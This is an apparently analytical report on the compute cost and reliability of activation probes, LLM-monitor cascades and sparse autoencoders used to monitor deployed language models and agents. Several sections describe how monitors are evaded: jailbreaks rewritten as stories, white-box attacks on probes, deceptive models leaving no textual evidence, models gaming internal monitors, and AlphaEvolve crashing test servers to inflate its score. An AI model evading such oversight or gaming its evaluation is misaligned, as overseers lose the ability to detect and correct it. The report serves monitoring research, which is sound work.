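The weighted error uses the same weights of 50, 5 and 2 that the team used to set its thresholds. By this measure, the probe beats Flash Lite but not Flash or Pro. A caption in the paper describes the probes as performing better than language models, but elsewhere the text calls them comparable to Flash and Pro, which fits the numbers better. A plain weighted average of the nine rates is higher, at about 4.2% for the probe and 3.1% for Flash, so the paper must combine the test sets in some other way. The four classifiers rank in the same order under both methods.

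The ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. In an appendix, the team gives a missed attack a weight of 1 instead of 5. The probe's error is then 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But the new weights also raise the probe's threshold, so it misses 17% of short attacks and 39% of attacks spread over several turns.

The error bars are wide and most of them overlap. The bars for probes and language models also measure different things. A probe's bar shows how much the result might change if the team trained another 100 copies and picked the best, while a language model's bar shows the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts. Some of the test sets are small. For example, the published rates for harmless multi-turn conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 conversations, so a single one would change the rate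 by 1.6 percentage points. The results put the probe in the same range as Flash and Pro, but they are too uncertain to show which is best.

Even so, the probe would be a poor check on its own. It flags 0.7% of ordinary prompts, or 7,000 false alarms per million, while Anthropic's full system flagged 0.05% of its traffic.

### Sending the uncertain cases to Flash

The team therefore built a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Flash classifies the prompts in between. In Anthropic's cascade, the larger classifier checks every prompt the probe scores as suspicious, including the most blatant cases. Google's system avoids calling the larger model on blatant cases, but it flags those prompts based on the probe's score alone.

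The search for good thresholds starts with Flash judging every prompt. It then moves prompts to the probe a few at a time, starting with the highest and lowest probe scores, where the probe is most confident. Each step takes prompts from whichever end adds less weighted error. The total error can fall at first, because the probe gets some prompts right that Flash gets wrong. For instance, the probe missed far fewer known jailbreaks than Flash, while Flash did much better on conversations with several turns.

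The best cascade had a lower error than Flash alone, although the error bars overlap again. Kramár and colleagues drew the curves by sweeping the thresholds and plotting the test results, which probably makes the best point look slightly better than it is. Combining the probe with Flash also worked better than combining it with Pro at every level of spending, even though the team left out the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens.

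The cascade's cost is less clear. The paper gives the share of cases that Flash reads as 8% in one place and about 3% in an appendix, and the cost as roughly one-fiftieth of running Flash on everything. If all prompts cost the same, reading 8% of them would cost about one-twelfth as much as reading them all, and reading 3% about one thirty-third. One-fiftieth is possible if the uncertain prompts are shorter than average, but the paper doesn't show the calculation. Since the monitored model is also Flash, the three figures suggest an overhead of between 2% and 8%, and probably less once you count the compute the monitored model uses to write its answers.

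The share on live traffic could also be quite different, because the test sets contain far more attacks and borderline requests than a real service would receive.

### Why training on long prompts costs so much

The attention probe could handle long prompts when the team included them in its training. Its weighted error was 2.38%, slightly lower than the selected probe's 2.64%. The obstacle to training on long prompts was moving the data.

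If Gemini's activations are about as wide as Kimi K2's, one layer's activations take up about 143 megabytes for a prompt of 10,000 tokens and about 14 gigabytes for a prompt of a million. Google's team could load all the short training data into the chips' fast memory once and reuse it for 1,000 rounds of training. The long data didn't fit even on large clusters, so the chips had to load it in pieces during every round and spent much of their time waiting.

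The engineers wrote a custom loading system that improved their use of the chips about fivefold. They also had to use smaller batches and mix short and long examples so that the training data didn't drift within a round. The whole process cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

The multiplier may not matter much for a single probe, because training one is a small job. It becomes a problem because developers compare many designs, train each one many times and repeat the exercise for new models and new kinds of misuse.

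Changing the probe's design avoided most of this work. The max-of-rolling-means probe, trained only on short prompts, came within 0.3 percentage points of the probe trained on long ones. The team still had to test it on long prompts, so it spread them across many ordinary processors. A developer therefore still has to produce activations for long prompts, but doesn't have to cycle through them a thousand times.

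The new probe designs seem to matter mainly when live inputs differ from the training data. An ordinary attention probe on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B did about as well as any other method tested on 12 public datasets where the test inputs resembled the training data. Its median AUROC was 97.5, compared with 94.4 for a simple linear method from earlier work.

### A hundred copies and an automated search

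A probe's training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and the probe's quality varies with the seed. The team trained 100 copies of each design with different seeds and kept the one that did best on the validation data, which the team also used to set thresholds. Choosing the best copy instead of a typical one cut the weighted error by an average of 0.8 percentage points across designs, but the median reduction was only 0.3 points.

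The choice of design mattered more than the choice of copy. A typical mean-pooled linear probe had an error of 6.4%, compared with 2.5% for the best design. For the selected probe, the typical copy had an error of about 2.7%, the chosen copy 2.6% and the best of the hundred 2.2%. That best copy would have roughly matched Pro, but the team could not have identified it from the validation data. Better validation data might help more than extra training runs.

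The team also used AlphaEvolve to design probes. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score well. Starting from an attention probe, it produced and tested about 2,500 designs, and rediscovered MultiMax early in the run. Its final design adds learned gates and uses the lowest token scores as well as the highest. This design had an error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the original attention probe, and was statistically indistinguishable from the team's own best designs.

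The comparison slightly favors AlphaEvolve. Its probes were trained on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to decide which designs to keep. Kramár and colleagues argue that this made little difference, because the design it found also did well on other data with another model.

The search still needed experts. Some early gains came from lucky seeds, so the engineers had to average several training runs per design. In a related search for attacks, AlphaEvolve raised its score by making the test servers crash, because the scoring counted a missing answer as a success. Late in the run, the programs filled up with comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one instruction asked for crazy suggestions. The paper describes a cycle of small runs, debugging and larger runs, with a lot of extra work to build a test that the search can't exploit. The same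 search on long prompts would have been much harder to justify, because each design would have cost 22 times as much to train.

### Probes that do more work on harder inputs

Another way to save computation is to let the probe itself stop early on easy cases. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms that capture how parts of the activation act in combination:

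score = w₀ + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ

Here z is the average activation over the prompt, k runs from 2 to 5, and r runs over 64 learned directions for each k. The researchers train the linear part first, freeze it, and then train each term on top of the earlier ones. The probe can therefore stop after any term and still give a sensible answer. In use, it turns the score so far into a probability of harm and stops if that probability is close enough to 0 or 1.

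On Google's open Gemma 3 27B, the linear probe has 5,377 parameters and the full version about 1.4 million. Both were trained on WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts, including many adversarial ones. Accuracy was measured by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The linear probe scored 86.9 out of 100 and the full version 88.5. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 86.6 without being tuned for this dataset. With early stopping, the probe was about as accurate as the full version but used only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

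For a large deployed model, though, early stopping saves almost no compute. The full probe takes about 2.8 million operations and runs once per prompt, because it reads an average over the prompt. Gemma 3 27B takes about 54 billion operations per token, so even running every term of the probe on every token would add only one part in 20,000. The design could still reduce a cascade's compute if its extra accuracy left fewer uncertain cases for the language model.

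Oldfield and colleagues' probe also has the weakness that Kramár and colleagues were trying to fix. Its linear part and all its later terms use the same average, so a short attack in a very long prompt is diluted before it reaches any of them. Oldfield and colleagues didn't test long inputs, but they did test their probes on other datasets. On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, the full version flagged 8% of the prompts labelled harmless. They attribute this mainly to differences in how the datasets define harmful content. A developer would have the same problem if it used a public dataset to enforce its own policy.

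Other work makes the activations easier for probes to read. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) studies probes that read the activations after the system adds a short instruction describing the task to the end of the user's message. It cites an earlier finding by Tillman and Mossing that such instructions help probes on unfamiliar kinds of input. The system then discards the instruction so that it doesn't affect the rest of the conversation. The model still has to process the added tokens, but after a million-token prompt the extra computation would not be noticeable.

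### What the probes don't stop, and what Google has deployed

None of these designs did much against attackers who adapt to the check. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack to make the request a natural part of a story, and a separate model confirmed that the rewritten prompts still produced harmful answers. The selected probe missed 42% of these prompts and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks, and they cite research suggesting that this may be impossible. They recommend using probes alongside other measures, such as action against abusive users' accounts.

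Differences in the probes' inputs may explain part of the gap between this result and Anthropic's. Anthropic's probe uses every layer and monitors the answer as the model writes it, so it has another chance to detect a harmful exchange if it misses a disguised request. Google's study tested neither option. The two companies also tested different attacks on different subjects, so their figures can't show which probe is more robust.

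The paper reports that Google has deployed probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini, and that its findings informed that deployment. It doesn't give the deployed probes' design, the share of traffic they flag or their overhead. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, doesn't mention probes or the cost of monitoring. It does report that earlier models in the Gemini 3 series had reached the company's alert threshold for cyber capabilities, which led to extra testing, although 3.5 Flash stayed below the level the company treats as critical. According to Help Net Security's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026), Google said in July that Gemini 3.6 Flash had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse.

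*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a monitor of this kind is tied to one version of a model, so each of these releases may also require new probes. Google would then have to repeat the tests on long prompts too.

A company will probably want probes for more than one kind of misuse. *GateWatch* (2026), which proposes a more compact kind of probe, warns that the overhead of ordinary probes adds up when many run together, and it tests 1,000 of its own at once. On Kimi K2, 1,000 linear probes on one layer would add about 0.02% to the forward pass, and 1,000 of Google's selected probes would add about 2.3%, not counting any second opinions.

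## Probes that watch agents: Kimi K3 and OpenAI's internal traffic

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. It runs a command or calls another program, reads the result and decides what to do next. Google tested its probes on prompts and Anthropic runs its probe on conversations about weapons, but an agent working on a large code repository can process hundreds of thousands of tokens before it finishes. Harm can also build up across steps that each look ordinary, such as listing the files on a server and opening a network connection as part of a break-in.

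### The price of rereading a session

Kimi K3, the successor to Kimi K2, is a convenient example because its prices are public. The newsletter item *Kimi K3 marks a big shift in AI development* lists $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Input the server has recently processed and stored costs about $0.30 per million tokens. The model accepts up to a million tokens at once.

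Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens, for a total of 200,000. An LLM monitor at K3's prices could read the finished session for $0.60, but by then the agent has already acted. To stop the agent partway, the monitor has to give a verdict after every step. If it rereads the session from the start each time, it processes 10.1 million tokens and costs about $30. Caching the earlier computation lowers that to about $3.60, or $3.6 million for a million sessions, not including the cost of the monitor's output.

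A probe avoids this problem because it reads each activation once, as the agent produces it, and keeps a running total. Over the whole session, a linear probe on one layer of K3 would take about 2.9 billion operations, about 1/70 of what K3 uses to process a single token.

Long sessions make false alarms more likely. If a probe judged each of the 100 steps separately, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each, it would raise at least one alarm in 9.5% of harmless sessions. This assumes the errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster in a few odd sessions, which would lower the figure.

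### Goodfire's monitors on Kimi K3

In October 2026 Goodfire offered probes on Kimi K3 through Baseten, a company that runs open models for customers. A host can install probes on K3 because Moonshot AI shares the weights. Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* says the company received the weights before the public release and serves the model with the full million-token context.

Goodfire compared the cost of its probes with that of two LLM monitors:

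| Monitor | Cost per million exchanges | Multiple of the probes' cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's probes | $185 | 1 |
| Cheaper LLM monitor | $5,420 | 29 |
| More expensive LLM monitor | about $200,000 | about 1,080 |

The probes caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions and flagged 5.5% of harmless ones. Running four probes added less than 2% to latency, the delay before a user gets a response. Goodfire, which sells the probes, made all these measurements itself.

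The cost is at least plausible. If an average exchange has 10,000 tokens of stored input and 500 tokens of output, K3 costs about one cent per exchange at list prices, or $10,500 per million exchanges. The probes would add 1.8% to that cost, and the cheaper LLM monitor would add 52%. The more expensive monitor would cost 19 times as much as K3. These figures depend heavily on the assumed length, but the more expensive monitor would not be a small addition at any reasonable length.

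If the delay is anywhere near 2%, nearly all of it comes from copying activations and coordinating with the serving software, so faster probes would barely reduce it. Four linear probes on one layer would take about 57,000 operations per token, while K3 takes about 208 billion. Even if Goodfire's probes are as elaborate as the design Google selected, four of them would add only about one part in 35,000 to K3's computation.

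### What the second looks cost

The $185 buys a score for each exchange. Somebody or something still has to deal with the alarms, and at a rate of 5.5%, a million harmless exchanges produce 55,000 second looks. The two LLM monitors give a range of prices for those:

| | Cheaper LLM monitor | More expensive LLM monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on all exchanges | $185 | $185 |
| 55,000 second looks | $298 | $11,000 |
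| **Total for the cascade** | **$483** | **$11,185** |
| LLM monitor on all exchanges | $5,420 | $200,000 |
| Saving | 11-fold | 18-fold |

The cascade is still worthwhile, but the saving shrinks from 29-fold to 11-fold in one case and from about 1,080-fold to 18-fold in the other. With the more expensive monitor, the second looks account for 98% of the cost. Nearly all of the compute in Anthropic's cascade also went to the second stage.

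The $185 can't include 55,000 second checks at these rates, since they would cost $298 even with the cheaper monitor. But the 55,000 figure mixes two units, because it is 5.5% of a million exchanges, and Goodfire's error rates are per session while its prices are per exchange.

If the million exchanges come from 20,000 harmless sessions of 50 exchanges each, the probes flag 1,100 sessions. If the second monitor reads each of those in full, it reads 55,000 exchanges and the costs in the table don't change. If it reads only the exchange that triggered each flag, it reads 1,100, which costs about $6 at the lower rate and $220 at the higher one. The $185 could then include a second check by the cheaper monitor. But reading one exchange loses much of the benefit of monitoring the whole session, because the evidence may be spread over many steps.

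The flagged sessions are also probably longer than average, because a long session gives a probe more chances to fire. There may therefore be more than 55,000 exchanges to reread. But if the LLM monitors' price per exchange already includes rereading the earlier exchanges, reading a whole session once would cost less than 50 times that price.

Human review costs much more than either monitor. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,100 flagged sessions would take 183 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is about $9,200, or 50 times the cost of the probes. If one session in a thousand were malicious, only about one flag in 60 would be correct. An LLM monitor that cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept the real attacks would leave about 30 sessions, which a person could review in five hours.

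The 5.5% depends heavily on which harmless sessions Goodfire used, since Google's selected probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary prompts. If Goodfire's harmless sessions were mostly legitimate security work, a service with mixed traffic would see far fewer alarms. At the Google probe's 0.7% rate for ordinary prompts, the service would need 7,000 second looks, costing $38 or $1,400. A customer whose staff do penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission) could see more than 5.5% of its harmless sessions flagged.

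Paying for a better second monitor doesn't help with the 7% of malicious sessions that the probes miss. The operator can catch more of them by lowering the probes' threshold, but the second monitor would then have to review more exchanges. Doubling the false alarms would add about $300 per million exchanges with the cheaper monitor and $11,000 with the more expensive one.

### OpenAI's first layer

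OpenAI uses probes in a cascade for a different purpose. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic for misaligned models and for agents that take unauthorised actions. The first layer, which the company calls Layer 0, consists of activation probes. Next comes a model-based reviewer (an LLM monitor in this report's terms), followed by an investigative agent, a further stage of automated investigation, and then people.

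An investigative agent probably costs far more per case than a reviewer that reads a session once, so the order of the layers matters. If layer i costs cᵢ per exchange and passes on a share pᵢ of what it reads, the average cost per exchange is

c₀ + p₀c₁ + p₀p₁c₂ + p₀p₁p₂c₃

Goodfire's prices aren't OpenAI's, but they give a rough idea of the costs. Suppose probes cost $185 per million exchanges and send 5.5% of them to a reviewer. The reviewer costs $5,420 per million exchanges it receives and sends 5% of those to a third layer, which costs $200,000 per million. The total is about $1,030 per million exchanges, including $550 for the third layer. Without the reviewer, the third layer alone would cost $11,000.

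Misses accumulate in the same way. If each of three layers catches 93% of the bad cases that reach it, the system catches about 80%. Only checks outside the cascade can reveal what the first layer failed to pass on. OpenAI lists three kinds of test: recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. An audit of randomly sampled sessions can find behaviour that never triggered the probes, but the sample has to be large if that behaviour is very rare. If one session in 100,000 is bad, an auditor would need to read about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad session.

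Internal traffic is also an unusual place to use probes, because OpenAI is looking for cases in which the model itself does something its users didn't ask for. In Goodfire's case, the suspect is usually the user, whose aim tends to show in the request. In OpenAI's case, the request may be innocent, and a model that was hiding its aims might write nothing suspicious. A probe is most valuable here if it detects something the text doesn't show, and the research on whether probes can do that is mixed.

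### Reading the case but not the rule

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that probes can fail to track what they are meant to detect. The paper audits probes and guard models, which are language models fine-tuned as safety classifiers. Companies use such detectors to check whether a model's output breaks a written rule, for instance on privacy or financial regulation.

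The researchers deleted the rule, shuffled it or swapped it for another, and the verdicts hardly changed. They call this rule blindness. For example, if a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days and the company kept it for 400, a guard model correctly flags the violation, but it also flags the same case when the rule is missing or about something else. Some guards never receive the rule, so they couldn't have used it. But one guard designed to read custom rules pointed to the right clause 91% to 95% of the time and still barely changed its verdict when the researchers replaced that clause with one that allowed the conduct.

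Sadhu and colleagues also built a test that crosses two rules with two scenarios. For example, one rule might require companies to delete data within 90 days, and the other might require them to keep it for at least a year. One company keeps its data for 400 days, and another deletes it after 60. Each company breaks one rule and obeys the other, so a detector that relies only on the company's conduct gets exactly half of the four combinations right.

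A linear probe cannot pass this test if the activation holds the rule and the scenario as separate pieces of information. In that case the probe's score is r + s, with r from the rule and s from the scenario. The two violations together contain each rule once and each scenario once, and so do the two permitted cases. Both pairs therefore have the same total score, and no threshold can separate the violations from the permitted cases. The probe can succeed only if the model has already computed how the rule applies to the scenario and its activations contain the result. This may partly explain why step-by-step reasoning passed the test when none of the fast detectors did.

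The team's own probe needs about as little compute as a probe can. It takes the average activation for ten texts that comply with a rule, subtracts the average for ten that violate it, and scores a new text by how far its activation lies along the difference. Calibration takes 20 forward passes and no training, although choosing the layer and the threshold requires more labelled examples. On data similar to its calibration texts, the probe had an AUROC of 95.2, compared with 74.9 for the guard model Llama Guard 3.

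The probe did worse on unfamiliar data. The team pooled examples from 11 collections, leaving out a different one each time to test the probe on. The average AUROC was 72.8, the same as for a bag-of-words model, which counts words and ignores their order. The probe's threshold transferred even worse than its ranking of examples. With one fixed threshold across domains, the false positive rate at a 95% detection rate rose to between 77% and 94%. A compliance probe used in a new setting would need fresh labelled cases before anyone could rely on its alarms.

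The probe and the bag-of-words model tie only on average, and their scores on individual collections differ widely. On the main compliance collection, from which the team had removed the sentences that state the legal outcome, the probe scored 78.3 and the bag-of-words model scored 52.3, which is close to guessing. On a collection of legal questions, the probe scored 54.9 and the bag-of-words model 86.5. So the probe picks up more than vocabulary, but it seems to detect wrongdoing in general rather than violations of the rule in question.

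Many public tests don't distinguish detectors that have learned the rules from those that rely on word counts. In four of the seven compliance benchmarks examined, word counts alone solved most of the task. On one of the four, DynaBench, word counts scored 98.2 and the probe scored 78.4. A seller could report an excellent score on such a benchmark with a detector that had learned nothing about the rules.

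The audit's evidence is limited because most of its probe results come from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and a much larger model may work out more about a rule before it writes anything. Ten pairs of examples are also very few. But more elaborate detectors, including one trained on the same activations, didn't use the rule either, so a better probe alone may not be enough.

In hacking monitors, rule blindness could appear as a failure to account for permission. A penetration tester may run the same commands as a criminal, but under a contract that permits them. That contract may have appeared in the agent's context 100,000 tokens earlier, or not at all. A probe that detects hacking techniques would catch most criminals but also flag many testers. That may be acceptable in the first stage of a cascade if the second stage checks the contract, but it would be a serious fault in a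 system that blocks sessions on the probe's score alone.

### Tests of deception probes

A model's wording may reveal less when the model is being deceptive. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, an article from the non-profit FAR.AI, describes the main worry as a model that passes its evaluations by deceiving its testers, then causes harm after release. A monitor that reads only the text would be vulnerable to the same deception.

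The most encouraging results come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with two simple datasets, one of instructions to be honest or dishonest and one of short role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic behaviour, such as hiding insider trading from a manager or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of unrelated chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The paper still concludes that this isn't good enough for a robust defence.

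In such a test, the text often contains evidence of the deception. The prompt may push the model to deceive, or the model may write out its plan before answering, and the probe reads those tokens too. *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence* (2025) found that removing this evidence before scoring lowered AUROC by 10 to 30 points, depending on the behaviour. Probes also did much worse on models trained to misbehave without saying so, which is the case that matters most for a monitor like OpenAI's.

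*Liars' Bench* (2025) widens the test to nearly 73,000 lies and honest answers from four open models. Its seven datasets vary the model's reason for lying and what the lie is about. The detection methods it tested, including probes, consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone didn't show that the model had lied.

One could reply that this sets the bar too high. A probe that detects no more than an LLM monitor is still useful if it costs a thousandth as much to run, and for most misuse the evidence is in the text. Probes also seem to add a little to what text monitors detect. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (2025) compared a monitor given only the text with one also given the probe's scores for each token, and found that the scores produced gains it calls weak but encouraging. In Anthropic's cascade, combining a probe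 with a text classifier also worked better than combining two text classifiers.

The LessWrong post *Rogue AI agents* reports internal features that predict an agent's tool calls and risks before it acts, including signals about password changes and access permissions. The post raises the same doubt, that probes may partly recover evidence already in the context, and leaves open whether such signals would catch failures that existing monitors miss. An early warning would still have some value because it could stop an agent before it ran a command. But an agent about to change a password has usually read something about passwords, so the signal may reflect the task more than any intention.

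*Rogue AI agents* also warns that if developers use an internal monitor to decide which models to deploy, models may learn to game it. Attackers can game probes too. When Sadhu and colleagues used their probe to choose the best of several candidate answers, the share that passed automatic checks rose by 5.2 percentage points, but a white-box attack wiped out the gain. Users of a hosted service don't normally have white-box access, but Kimi K3's weights are public, so an attacker could train similar probes and practise against them.

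A probe's reading may be more specific if it is taken after an added instruction, as in *Prompted to Discriminate*. Tillman and Mossing (2025) call this "prompted probing" in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. OpenAI's summary post, *Investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders*, reports that the method needs little training data and outperforms both a probe alone and asking the model directly. To detect lies, FAR.AI's article suggests asking the model whether it answered everything as the user would expect if fully informed, filling in "yes" as the model's answer, and checking whether the activations register a lie. The article says it is still an open question whether this is practical.

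The extra computation depends mostly on how often the system queries the model. A 200-token question at the end of a 200,000-token session adds about 0.1% to the tokens the model processes. Repeating the question after each of 100 steps adds 10%, far more than any of the probes would add alone.

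## Sparse autoencoders on Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemma: building the dictionary and running it

Judging by the published figures, developers can afford to build a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for one layer of a trillion-parameter model. The benefit of running one on a deployed model is less clear, because ordinary probes have outperformed SAEs on most of the detection tasks where researchers have compared them.

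### How an SAE splits an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. In the version described by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the encoder first computes a raw score for every feature:

z = E x + b

Here x is the activation, E is a table of learned weights with one row per feature, and b is a list of learned constants. Each raw score is the same calculation that a linear probe makes. A sparsity rule called JumpReLU then sets most of the scores to zero, using a learned threshold θᵢ for each feature i:

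fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0

With a threshold of 1.5, a raw score of 2.1 stays at 2.1 and a raw score of 0.8 becomes 0. Another common rule, TopK, keeps the K highest scores at each token and sets the rest to 0.

The decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = D f + c

Each column of D is one feature's direction in activation space, and c is another list of learned constants. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

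loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second adds λ for each active feature, so using one more feature lowers the loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than λ. A higher λ gives shorter lists of active features, which are easier to read, but a less accurate copy of the activation.

An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly. To measure the effect of this error, Lieberum and colleagues put the reconstructed activation back into the model and checked how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Their SAEs did worst on a multilingual dataset, probably because they were trained mostly on English text. An SAE trained on few agent sessions may similarly do a poor job of reconstructing activations from those sessions.

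### Naming the features

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label features. The model reads some passages that activate a feature and some that don't, then writes a description of the feature. Next, it gets the description with a shuffled list of passages and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature. The description's score depends on how well the model does this.

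Labelling the features costs little. At the rates EleutherAI estimated for GPT-2, 65,536 features would cost about $57 to $370 to label, and a million would cost about $900 to $5,700. Features of a larger model may cost more because they may need longer passages and a better labeller.

These scores are only weak evidence that an SAE is good, though. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the result in its title, so a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has captured anything the model learned. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe another problem in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (2025). An SAE could use most of its features for particular pairs of neighbouring tokens, which are easy to label, and encode most of the important information in a few features that are always active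 and that people can't interpret. Its average score would still be excellent. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

Individual labels can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reports a feature that picked out Italian examples with an AUROC of 0.989. Its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an engineer searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

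### Collecting 3 billion activations overnight

An SAE is trained on a model's activations, which are first collected by running the model over a lot of text and saving what it computes. This is called harvesting. In a February 2026 post, Goodfire describes harvesting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, the version of Kimi K2 that reasons at length before it answers. Goodfire collected activations for 3 billion tokens, which take up about 33 terabytes compressed and would take up 43 terabytes uncompressed at two bytes per number.

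The model needs eight GPUs, and each group of eight (a node) processed 14,000 tokens per second:

3 billion tokens ÷ 14,000 per second ≈ 214,000 seconds ≈ 60 hours on one node

60 hours ÷ 10 nodes = 6 hours

10 nodes × 8 GPUs × 6 hours = 480 GPU-hours

Goodfire reports the speed and the six hours but doesn't name the GPUs or give a price. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, the 480 GPU-hours of harvesting would cost $1,440. They would cost $960 at $2 and $2,400 at $5. These estimates exclude training the SAE, storing the data and paying the engineers.

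Training the SAE probably adds little to the total compute if the dictionary is small. An SAE with 65,536 features on Kimi K2 has about 940 million weights. By the 6N rule, one pass over 3 billion activations takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a tenth of the 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in the forward passes that produced them. With a million features, training takes about 1.4 times as many operations as the forward passes. Developers usually train several SAEs to compare settings, which multiplies the compute for training but not for collecting the activations.

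So the raw computation for a first dictionary costs thousands of dollars rather than millions. The engineering keeps the cost this low. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach would have taken close to a week on the same hardware, which is about 13,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000 at the same assumed rent.

### Why fast serving software gets in the way

Goodfire got its speed by modifying SGLang, an open-source program for serving large models. Such programs keep GPUs busy by rearranging the work, which makes it harder to tell which activation belongs to which token.

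SGLang joins tokens from unrelated requests into one long list and processes them together. It also cuts long prompts into chunks, so the activations for one document can arrive in several batches. The harvesting code has to split each batch back into separate documents and work out where each chunk belongs. Eight GPUs each hold a slice of the model's weights, so no single GPU has the full activation in the middle of a layer. Goodfire therefore copies the activation at the end of the layer, after the GPUs have combined their results.

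Saving activations can also stall the model, because the GPUs would sit idle most of the time if they had to wait for each activation to reach a disk. Goodfire's code first copies the activation to a spare area of GPU memory, which is very fast, so the model can keep running. A separate process moves the copy to ordinary memory, and another compresses it, attaches the document and position it came from, and writes it to disk. Before compression, saving one layer produces about 200 megabytes per second per node, and saving all 61 would produce about 12 gigabytes per second.

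Goodfire harvested activations only while the model was reading finished texts, but a runtime check would also have to work while the model is writing. During writing, serving programs often replay a prerecorded sequence of GPU instructions to save time, which makes it hard to add a step that runs only sometimes. Goodfire didn't support these recordings. It later used the same modified software to turn features up and down while the model was reasoning, so the obstacle isn't fundamental, but harvesting code may not work on live traffic at full speed.

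### Hundreds of dictionaries for Gemma

Goodfire's SAE covers one layer, while Google DeepMind has built SAEs for every layer of several smaller models. Its Gemma Scope collection, released in July 2024, covers the Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. It contains more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million features, many of which probably overlap.

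According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), building the Gemma Scope autoencoders took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues report that it took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and that share is roughly 6 × 10²² operations. This is about 300 times the computation in Goodfire's forward passes through Kimi K2, even though Kimi K2 is a much larger model.

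Most of the difference comes from the number of SAEs. The team released more than 2,000, counting versions with different levels of sparsity. Training a single SAE takes fairly little compute. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, an SAE with 131,072 features processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds, so training on 8 billion activations takes about a day.

Storage was a bigger problem. Activations for 8 billion tokens from one position in one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and the project stored about 20 pebibytes in total. Training one SAE at full speed requires reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk, so the engineers built servers that read the data once and shared it among several training jobs.

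Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. The gap may be smaller when activations are generated very efficiently. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing Goodfire's 33 terabytes would cost $660 a month, about half the $1,440 it would cost to regenerate them.

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes transcoders as well as SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, almost five times as much as for the first release, and more than a trillion trained parameters. McDougall and colleagues describe a full suite as costly compared with probes.

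A developer doesn't necessarily have to train a new SAE from scratch after every model update. SAEs that Lieberum and colleagues trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the chat version, judging by how much they disturbed the model's predictions. Smith and colleagues recommend training an SAE on general text first, then fine-tuning it on a small amount of chat data.

### The complete dictionary that nobody has built

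A glossary from the software company Klu (2026) gives the sizes of the best-known SAE dictionaries of 2024. Anthropic trained three SAEs on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with between 1 million and 34 million features, and OpenAI trained one on GPT-4 with 16 million. Anthropic said at the time that finding every feature with its existing methods would take far more compute than training the model had. OpenAI thought that fully mapping a frontier model might require billions or trillions of features.

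Since then, developers have mostly extended SAEs to new models and more layers instead of trying to complete a dictionary. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, before the company moved on to Kimi K2 Thinking. Goodfire's low-priced run produced a partial dictionary for one layer, so it doesn't refute the 2024 statements.

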